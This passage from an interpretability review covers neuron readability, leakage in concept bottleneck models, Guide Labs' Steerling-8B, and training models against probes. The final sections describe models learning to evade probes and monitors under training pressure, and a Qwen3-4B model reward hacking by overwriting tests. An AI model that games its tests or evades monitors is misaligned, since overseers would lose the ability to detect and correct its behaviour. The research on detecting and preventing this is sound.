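The first test is easy to pass because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" could pick out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. The second is much harder because it puts the predicted values back into the model and measures the effect. The third shows that a description can lead to new inputs that activate the neuron, but not that the description covers every input that does.

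The simulation test covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. That would have been a serious gap for SoLU. It is less serious here because the team measured how much the model loses without the weak activations, and because nobody had trained this model to make its strong activations readable. Both reasons would need checking again if a developer started rewarding models for good descriptions of their strong activations.

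In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the same fixed vector. Earlier work mostly described a neuron by the text that activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

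In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers when it was moved between them. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. According to Part 2 of the study, neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours.

The 1% figure counts cases in which unrelated concepts occur together. A neuron could serve different purposes on different occasions without adding to it, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A person can predict what the John neuron will do to the output once it is active, but still needs a list of Johns to predict when it will be active.

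### How many neurons would someone have to read?

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the share of neurons that had to be kept for each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed more of them in total.

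| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share is therefore a poor proxy for how easily a person could follow the model. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, even if every neuron has a perfect label. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they asked a much narrower question, why the model prefers one form of a verb to another. People may be able to understand many specific behaviours without being able to fully explain even one prediction.

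The group also found reasons to think that the original figure of 7.8% was too low. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, intact. Counting that expert, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert that receives mostly one kind of token will have neurons that respond to that kind. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

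None of this tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A larger model could need more neurons because it stores more information, even if each neuron is as readable as before. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim in a separate labelling study.

### What labelled neurons leave out

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to the conclusions people drew from it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

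Potts's objection is weaker now than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their experiments in November. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with better labels. *Softmax Linear Units* made much the same point in 2022, that even if every neuron in a large model were easy to interpret, having millions of labels would not mean understanding the whole model. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

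The choice of test prompts is another concern. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that interpretability research was originally meant to explain and predict unexpected behaviour. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on the unusual inputs that lead to such behaviour.

Some of the overlap between features may also lie outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. This would explain how readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. It also fits the argument about preferred axes, since the residual stream has none.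 Later neurons would then have to extract their inputs from a mixture, and even after labelling every neuron correctly, a researcher would still have to work out which signals each one receives.

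## Does training on labelled concepts solve the problem?

Goodfire's neuron labels were guesses, made after training, about what each neuron did. With a concept bottleneck, people instead choose the concepts and label examples before training, and the network has to predict those concepts and base its answer on them.

### Two losses

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. One network, $g$, turns an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, into one score for each named concept, such as "striped wings". A second network, $f$, receives only these scores and predicts the answer $y$, such as the species. Joint training minimizes two losses at once:

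$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)}_{\text{prediction loss}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_i \ell\big(g_i(x),\,c_i\big)}_{\text{concept loss}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true label for concept $i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the concept loss. Sequential training instead fits $g$ to the concept labels first and then trains $f$ on $g$'s scores, so the task loss doesn't affect $g$. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept labels rather than the scores.

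The concept loss solves the problem identified by the impossibility theorem for every concept that has labels. Once position and size both have labels, a network that mixes them gets both wrong and has a higher loss, which is why a few labels helped small VAEs so much. But labels don't determine how the network represents anything without a label, and they don't fully determine the score for a labelled concept either.

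### How one score can carry two facts

Concept scores are usually soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has one concept, "large", and has to decide whether a bird is a bird of prey. The data contain four equally common kinds of bird.

| Bird | Large? | Bird of prey? | Score for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Swan | Yes | No | 0.97 |
| Kestrel | No | Yes | 0.03 |
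| Sparrow | No | No | 0.01 |

Half of the large birds are birds of prey, and so are half of the small ones, so size alone doesn't help identify birds of prey. The size scores are always on the correct side of 0.5, and the average concept loss is only 0.02 nats. Yet the second network can get every answer right, because only birds of prey score 0.99 or 0.03.

Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines its most direct form as a predicted concept having more mutual information with the answer than the true concept has:

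$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0.

Leakage also undermines one of the main advantages of a bottleneck, which is that people can correct it. Someone who sees the swan's score of 0.97 might set it to 1 to confirm that swans are large. The new score is closest to the eagle's, so the model may now classify the swan as a bird of prey. As with SoLU's faint activations, the model uses information in small differences that a reader would ignore.

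A lower concept loss doesn't necessarily help, because a concept score can encode a second fact unless it is exactly 0 or 1. Joint training encourages the model to encode such facts when they reduce the prediction loss.

### Leakage without a reward

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found this problem. The jointly trained model learned information about the answer in the layers before the concept layer. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel matters to a prediction, covered the whole bird for "wing pattern", and no saliency method highlighted the leg for "leg color". Independent training did not fix this.

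The labels may be part of the problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that in the bird data set, all pictures of the same species have the same concept labels. A network can therefore do well by recognizing the species and inferring concepts such as leg colour from it. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, Zarlenga and colleagues, 2023) found that these models fail to learn where a concept is located even when it always occupies the same part of the input.

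Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without joint training, which Margeloiu and colleagues had blamed for it. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the true answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, when true labels would have given 50%. The scores reflected how much each digit looked like a four or a five, and this resemblance followed the main way in which the digits differed from one another.

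The next experiment used three independent concepts, each true or false, and the model had to predict whether at least two were true. The bottleneck included only two of the concepts. Given only the correct labels for those two, no predictor can score above 0.875 on this task, where 1 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its outputs for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

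Mahinpei and colleagues tried two natural remedies, and neither solved the problem:

- They added a spare, unlabelled coordinate for the missing concept. It did not consistently learn that concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the labelled ones.
- They used concept whitening, an existing method that removes correlations between concept representations. The coordinates of one concept still revealed the others, partly because nonlinear dependence remained.

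The largest concept-based language model uses versions of both.

### Removing and measuring leakage

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the leakage in the bird example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should with uninformative concepts. Rounding works less well when there are many concepts, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

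*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc fix and draws on a more general standard. A good representation of a concept should be sufficient, keeping all the information about the concept, and minimal, keeping nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards sufficiency but does little for minimality. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. They were designed to be more accurate, but the extra numbers also leave more room for leakage.

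Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model recognize men. Its LEAK metric measures how much better the learned concepts predict the answer than the true ones do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly. However, their measure's stability depends on the classifier used, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

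A low leakage score can also be misleading when a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Leakage about the answer was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for probabilistic concepts. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such a bypass as itself a route for leakage. A leakage score therefore means little unless we also know how much of the answer passes through the named concepts.

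### A library of concepts for text

Earlier concept-based language models mostly handled narrow tasks that need only a short list of concepts, such as sorting news into sport and business. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the concept-based approach to Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models and serves this one through its product Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

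Nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an open language model from Mistral write tags for each, which produced 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm grouped the tags, and the Mistral model rated each group's coherence and named the coherent ones. Further steps merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts. Almost all describe what a text is about, while roughly 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

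A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. The Mistral model rated a sample of these labels 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means "tangentially related" and 3 means "moderately present". The labels are therefore noisy compared with those in dSprites, where the factors were known exactly. People rated samples from earlier stages about 0.4 points higher than the Mistral model did, so its ratings don't seem to have been inflated.

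### Three channels that always add up

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final internal state, $h$, into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts, } \hat{k}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts, } \hat{u}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels and get their meaning from training. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

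The score of a possible output token $y$ is the product of $h$ with a fixed vector $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

If the word "guitar" has a score of 8, known concepts such as "music" might contribute 1, unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1. This breakdown is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations it is used to explain.

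But the parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, so they would still add up if the directions were random and every name were wrong. Madsen and colleagues warn that a breakdown with a dominant residual would be exact but "practically vacuous". The breakdown also covers only the last step. A user can see that "music" raised the score of "guitar", but not how the 32 transformer layers made "music" active. Guide Labs states that it does not claim people can understand the whole model.

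Three losses, added to the usual loss for predicting text, encourage the model to use the channels properly.

The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines $k_{i,t}$, its activation for concept $i$ at each token $t$, into the probability that the concept appears at least once, $1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t})$. The concept loss compares this probability with the passage's label. If a passage has two tokens, each with an activation of 0.5, the probability is 0.75.

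The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct known concepts, which should shrink the residual.

**Independence loss.** Earlier generative models with concept bottlenecks used an orthogonality loss to keep the unknown part distinct from the known part. Steerling-8B has a statistical version that penalizes covariance between the two:

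$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} \propto \big\|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{k},\hat{u})\big\|_F^2$$

The right-hand side sums the squared covariances between each coordinate of $\hat{k}$ and each coordinate of $\hat{u}$. Madsen and colleagues argue that removing linear dependence is enough because output scores are linear in both channels. That seems right for dividing up a score, but it doesn't keep a named concept out of the unknown channel. Unknown features could respond whenever "music" is very weak or very strong. They would then carry information about music while having no covariance with it. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same loophole in concept whitening.

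To limit leakage into the known concepts, Guide Labs replaced the model's predicted activations with the true labels during training, every time at first and half the time by the end of pretraining. It phased this out during mid-training, a shorter stage on a different mix of text, because a deployed model has no true labels. From then on, the loss for predicting text could push extra information into the known activations, a risk that Madsen and colleagues describe. None of their four interpretability metrics would detect this leakage directly.

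### What the four metrics measure

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning | Did training target it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 | Yes |
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | Indirectly |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | Partly, in mid-training |

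A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that a model recognizes concepts well. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model can get a very low loss by almost always predicting "no". Guide Labs' annotator assigned about eight concepts to each passage in its test set. If the validation passages are similar, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 1 in 4,000, would have a loss of about 0.0023. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be more useful, though the incomplete labels make them hard to measure.

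The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning, which turns the model into a chat assistant, even though training still penalized it. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts behave differently in conversations, but they don't know the cause. Anyone assessing the assistant would need to measure the loss again instead of relying on the base model's results.

Concept contribution is the share of an output score that comes from the concept module:

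$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y|+|\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y|+|\hat{u}\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

After mid-training, this averaged 87.6%, leaving 12.4% for the residual. But the numerator includes the unknown concepts. In the "guitar" example, the contribution is 7/8, or 87.5%, although named concepts supply only one-eighth of the score. The metric doesn't show how much of the 87.6% comes from named concepts, which is what a reader most needs to know.

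Training raises the concept contribution through the reconstruction loss and by randomly removing the residual. Guide Labs also tried small models with no residual, whose concept contribution was necessarily 100%. These models predicted text much worse, and their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Madsen and colleagues rightly did not count the 100% contribution as an improvement in interpretability.

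Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four. For each concept, Guide Labs listed the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most, and the Mistral model rated how well they matched the concept's name. During mid-training, one loss trained each concept's direction to raise the probability of words typical of the concept, which is close to what the Mistral model rates. But alignment was already 3.73 before Guide Labs introduced that loss, so the loss can't explain most of the result.

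The true labels used in pretraining probably explain more of it. When a label switches on the "music" direction, the model learns to make that direction useful for predicting words in passages about music. In a smaller experiment, reducing the use of true labels to zero during pretraining lowered alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6. So supervision seems to connect names with effects on the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the "music" direction is active only for music, or that its strength carries no other information.

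### Steering and the human study

If the concept directions match their names, strengthening one should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts, and the Mistral model separately rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
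| Pretrained model, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Mid-trained model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly worked, which is causal evidence that many of the concepts' names fit. But it degraded the writing more than prompting did, and about a third of the concepts in the pretrained model never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which improved both scores.

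The human study tested whether people could recognize the concepts and how well the automated names fit them. Nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and tried to name the concept. They found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. Eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

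This is good evidence that the library's names make sense to people. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so the study did not test whether people can understand the model. Nobody had to predict what it would write, or how its output would change if a concept were turned off. Ross and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving people sliders for a small image model.

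### Cost and scale

Madsen and colleagues mainly claim that making a model interpretable reduces its performance only slightly, and that interpretability improves as models grow. To test the effect on performance, they trained ordinary and concept-based versions of two kinds of language model at several sizes. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens in blocks. They conclude that the concept module lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant as compute increases.

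The abstract refers to "three orders of magnitude of compute", but the budgets for these matched comparisons span a factor of only about 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of them. The concept module also makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The concept-based models appear to improve faster with size partly because this share shrinks. The trend still extrapolated fairly well, with a predicted loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B and an actual loss of 2.72.

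All four interpretability metrics also improved with compute. For the concept and independence losses, this mostly shows that larger models are better at minimizing their training losses. The improvement in alignment is more encouraging, since the small models had no loss that directly rewarded it.

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It compares the base models on seven tests and the instruction-tuned versions on six.

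| Model | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling-8B's base score is about 11% below the average of the other six, which is respectable given its smaller budget. After instruction tuning, the gap grows to about 26%. The other six are also fairly old models, far behind the best of late 2026. We can't attribute the gap to the concept module, because Guide Labs traced some early weaknesses to masking too much text and to a shortage of maths and code in the training data. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would be a much better comparison.

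Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that interpretability need not reduce performance. They report that language models based on their theory perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and call the supposed trade-off an artefact of model design. This gives Guide Labs' claim some support from a separate group, though the two groups have some connection, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback.

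One premise of the theory is that holding constant the concepts a user understands should also hold the model's output constant. Steerling-8B doesn't meet this standard, because its output can still change through the unknown concepts and the residual even if every named concept stays the same.

### When nobody knows the right concepts

The library reflects what its source documents are about, so 38% of its concepts fall under science. A model may also use concepts that no document is about, such as a strategy it developed during training. Such a concept has no label and could end up in the unknown concepts, the residual or the scores of named concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the missing concept leaked into the two named ones, and giving it its own coordinate did not reliably prevent this.

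Steerling-8B's unknown channel resembles a sparse autoencoder built into the model, with 101,196 features of which at most 128 are active. Madsen and colleagues point out that training runs that use the same library share the same named concepts, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoders. But the unknown concepts could still differ between random seeds, as a sparse autoencoder's features do, and after training someone would have to work out what each one means.

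Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking whether soft concept scores predict the answer much better than rounded ones. If they do, the list of concepts may be incomplete or badly chosen, and an expert can try to improve it. Guide Labs could test Steerling-8B by rounding its activations for known concepts and measuring how much worse it predicts text. A large gap would be a reason to look for a missing concept, but it wouldn't identify the concept, and some of the loss might only reflect uncertainty about the known ones.

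## Does an interpretability tool stay accurate when models are trained on its output?

Developers can use sparse weights or concept labels to train a model to be readable. They can also take a tool that already reads the model, such as a probe for toxic language, and reward or penalize the model based on the probe's output. This second kind of training is meant to improve the model's behaviour, but it can stop the probe from working.

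Training a model on a probe's output favours representations that exploit the probe's flaws. Disentanglement research offers little direct evidence on this risk because researchers usually computed their scores after training, rather than training models on them.

A small change in the activations can be enough to get round a probe. A linear probe scores an activation $h$ by

$$z(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

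and reports toxicity when the score is above zero. If training can calculate gradients through the probe, it gets the exact direction, $-w$, that lowers the score fastest. Suppose two toxic replies score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score −1 and −3. Lowering all four scores by 4 puts every reply below zero, so the probe reports no toxicity even if the model still writes the same replies.

The toxic replies still have the two highest scores, so lowering the threshold to −4 would catch both. The AUC, which is the probability that a random toxic reply scores higher than a random harmless one, is still 1. A high AUC after training therefore doesn't show that the probe still works at its old threshold.

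### The case against training on interpretability

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known objections to such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He would let developers train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the results of a tool that analyses this, because they need the tool to detect misbehaviour.

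Experiments support part of this argument by showing that models can learn to evade monitors, including probes, under enough training pressure. When Goodfire announced plans in early 2026 to use interpretability in training, critics feared that leading AI companies would buy the method and lose an independent check on their models.

### Goodfire's reply

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, responds to this concern in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). McGrath's broader proposal, "intentional design", is to control what a model learns from each example. For example, training on maths answers written in pirate slang improves a model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. McGrath used sparse autoencoder features to split the resulting update into labelled parts, so that a developer could in principle keep the maths and discard the slang.

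Deleting the "pirate" direction from the update fails because the model learns to represent the slang another way. McGrath concludes that a method should avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training changes each weight). The wanted behaviour should be easier to learn than a way around the tool.

McGrath accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers train against it naively. As safeguards, McGrath suggests running the probe on a frozen copy of the model and using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must be fast because they run constantly, while a test before release could use much slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. McGrath acknowledges that tools that share an assumption could fail together, and that these safeguards need extensive testing before anyone uses them on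 a leading model.

Critics replied that choosing among the parts of an update is safe only if someone can identify and correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure moves to the parts nobody understands. Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports this objection, since many of the features they find depend on the random seed. But the objection applies less strongly to the frozen-copy method, which doesn't require a complete list of features.

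### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire tested the frozen-copy method on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check the claims in Gemma's answers and grade attempts to repair the false ones.

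Four probes learned to predict these judgements. One finds factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. The other two probes grade retractions and corrections. The reward is their grade multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. If the trained model's activations shifted, as in the toxicity example, but its text stayed the same, neither the copy's activations nor the reward would change, so training can raise the reward only by changing the text.

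The model being trained could still find text that the frozen probe wrongly grades highly, just as it could with an ordinary reward model, a network that grades answers during training. The frozen copy is therefore a sensible safeguard, but the experiment provides little evidence about methods that directly optimize a model's own activations.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any repairs. Another 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that the effect on later claims gave a 24.9-point reduction even without the new training. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and using the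 probes to choose one.

There was little sign that the model had improved its score by becoming evasive, since it made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Using the probes to calculate rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The grading probes selected repairs about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, which is encouraging but comes from a single training run. The probe that flags false claims, which had not been part of the reward, caught 56% of hallucinations on the trained model, and 85% of its flags were correct. Those figures don't isolate the effect of training, because the test also relied on another probe to locate the claims.

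Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, though the team checked samples by hand. Prasad and colleagues think it is plausible that more optimization would eventually make the probes fail. Goodfire, which sells a platform for designing models, calls the result "only a first data point".

### Selecting answers or changing activations

A probe can also score the model being trained without letting training optimize the model's activations directly. The score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, argues that this puts less pressure on the probe than calculating gradients through it.

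Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts at a programming task, and training penalizes the 15 cheating attempts that a probe catches. Of the 17 attempts that aren't penalized, 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. But once training has removed the cheating that the probe can detect, any that remains is the kind it misses. If that cheating earns more reward than honest work, training will make it more common.

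*Steering RL Training*, a research project, tested this approach on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The programming environment had a loophole that let the model cheat by overwriting the tests for its code. Without intervention, the trained models cheated about 79% of the time. Adding a penalty whenever a probe flagged cheating reduced this to 0% across three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training.

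The project also tried other monitors and a method that discards flagged answers instead of penalizing them. The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in the runs where cheating became common and changed little in the others. The runs were too few to establish that training caused the fall.

*Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to reduce the reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. This kind of reasoning became less common, and the original probe's AUC stayed at 1.000 throughout. That is evidence that the model did not learn to evade the probe, but a test with a perfect AUC may be too easy to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

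Byrnes would separate the reward from the tool more completely, using human compassion as an example. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering. On Byrnes's account, rewards change what people want, while beliefs come from learning to predict the world, so the distress doesn't directly train people to stop recognizing suffering. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward training on their interpretability is almost certainly a bad idea. In a later correction, Byrnes adds that even a system with this separation could reinforce a deceptive plan that happened not to trigger the probe.

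### The outcome depends on the training method

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using the same kind of probe. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, on prompts made from toxic online comments.

The first method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a probe picked the least and most toxic as the preferred and rejected replies. For comparison, another run used an ordinary text classifier to pick them. The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate existing text. Here the text was the toxic comments, and Wehner and Fritz added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

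$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

In this method, gradients pass through the probe and act directly on the activations. After training the model, Wehner and Fritz tested "held-out" probes, which they had trained beforehand but not used to train the model, and new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
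|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Compared with the original model, which wrote toxic replies 22–23% of the time, DPO with probes reduced toxicity. The fine-tuning penalty at best slightly limited the increase caused by imitating toxic text.

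Probes lost the most accuracy in the DPO run that didn't use them. If training without a probe can reduce its accuracy this much, a drop after training on a probe doesn't by itself show that training on the probe caused it. To test that, the model should be compared with one trained towards the same goal without the probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes preserves the relevant features because the model has to distinguish replies that the probe scored differently.

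Fine-tuning with a penalty based on one probe lowered that probe's AUC to 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, which suggests slight evasion. A new probe reached 0.973, so the information was still there. Wehner and Fritz think most scores moved down but kept their order, in which case resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

These results are preliminary. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. They tested one small model. Toxicity is easy to see in the text, so a developer wouldn't need a probe to find it. They also could not tell whether DPO had removed the toxic processing or only kept it out of the replies.

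### Should researchers develop these methods?

Nanda argued in February 2026 that research on using model internals in training is reasonable and could help safety. Some goals are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching. All training optimizes some imperfect proxy, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Nanda also does not think it is settled that interpretability is reliable enough to serve as a final test.

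Critics commenting on Nanda's argument replied that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. If a company trains on behaviour, it can still check the internals, but if it trains on the internals and the warning signs disappear, they may only be hidden. One commenter expected companies to use any profitable method until someone proved that it hid warning signs, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, so another kind of probe might still work when one fails, and that researchers should test this.

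The two sides also disagreed about how soon this would matter. Nanda thought that adding model internals to leading companies' training systems would be too much trouble unless the benefit was large. Another commenter estimated that it would take a few days of programming.

Nanda was more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe during training. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. Repeatedly retraining the probe puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind.

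*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested both approaches on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with gradients passing through the probe. For a single probe, the loss on each token was

$$\max\big(0,\;1+z(h)\big)$$

which is zero once the probe's score is −1 or lower. A second term limited how far the model drifted from its original behaviour on harmless text.

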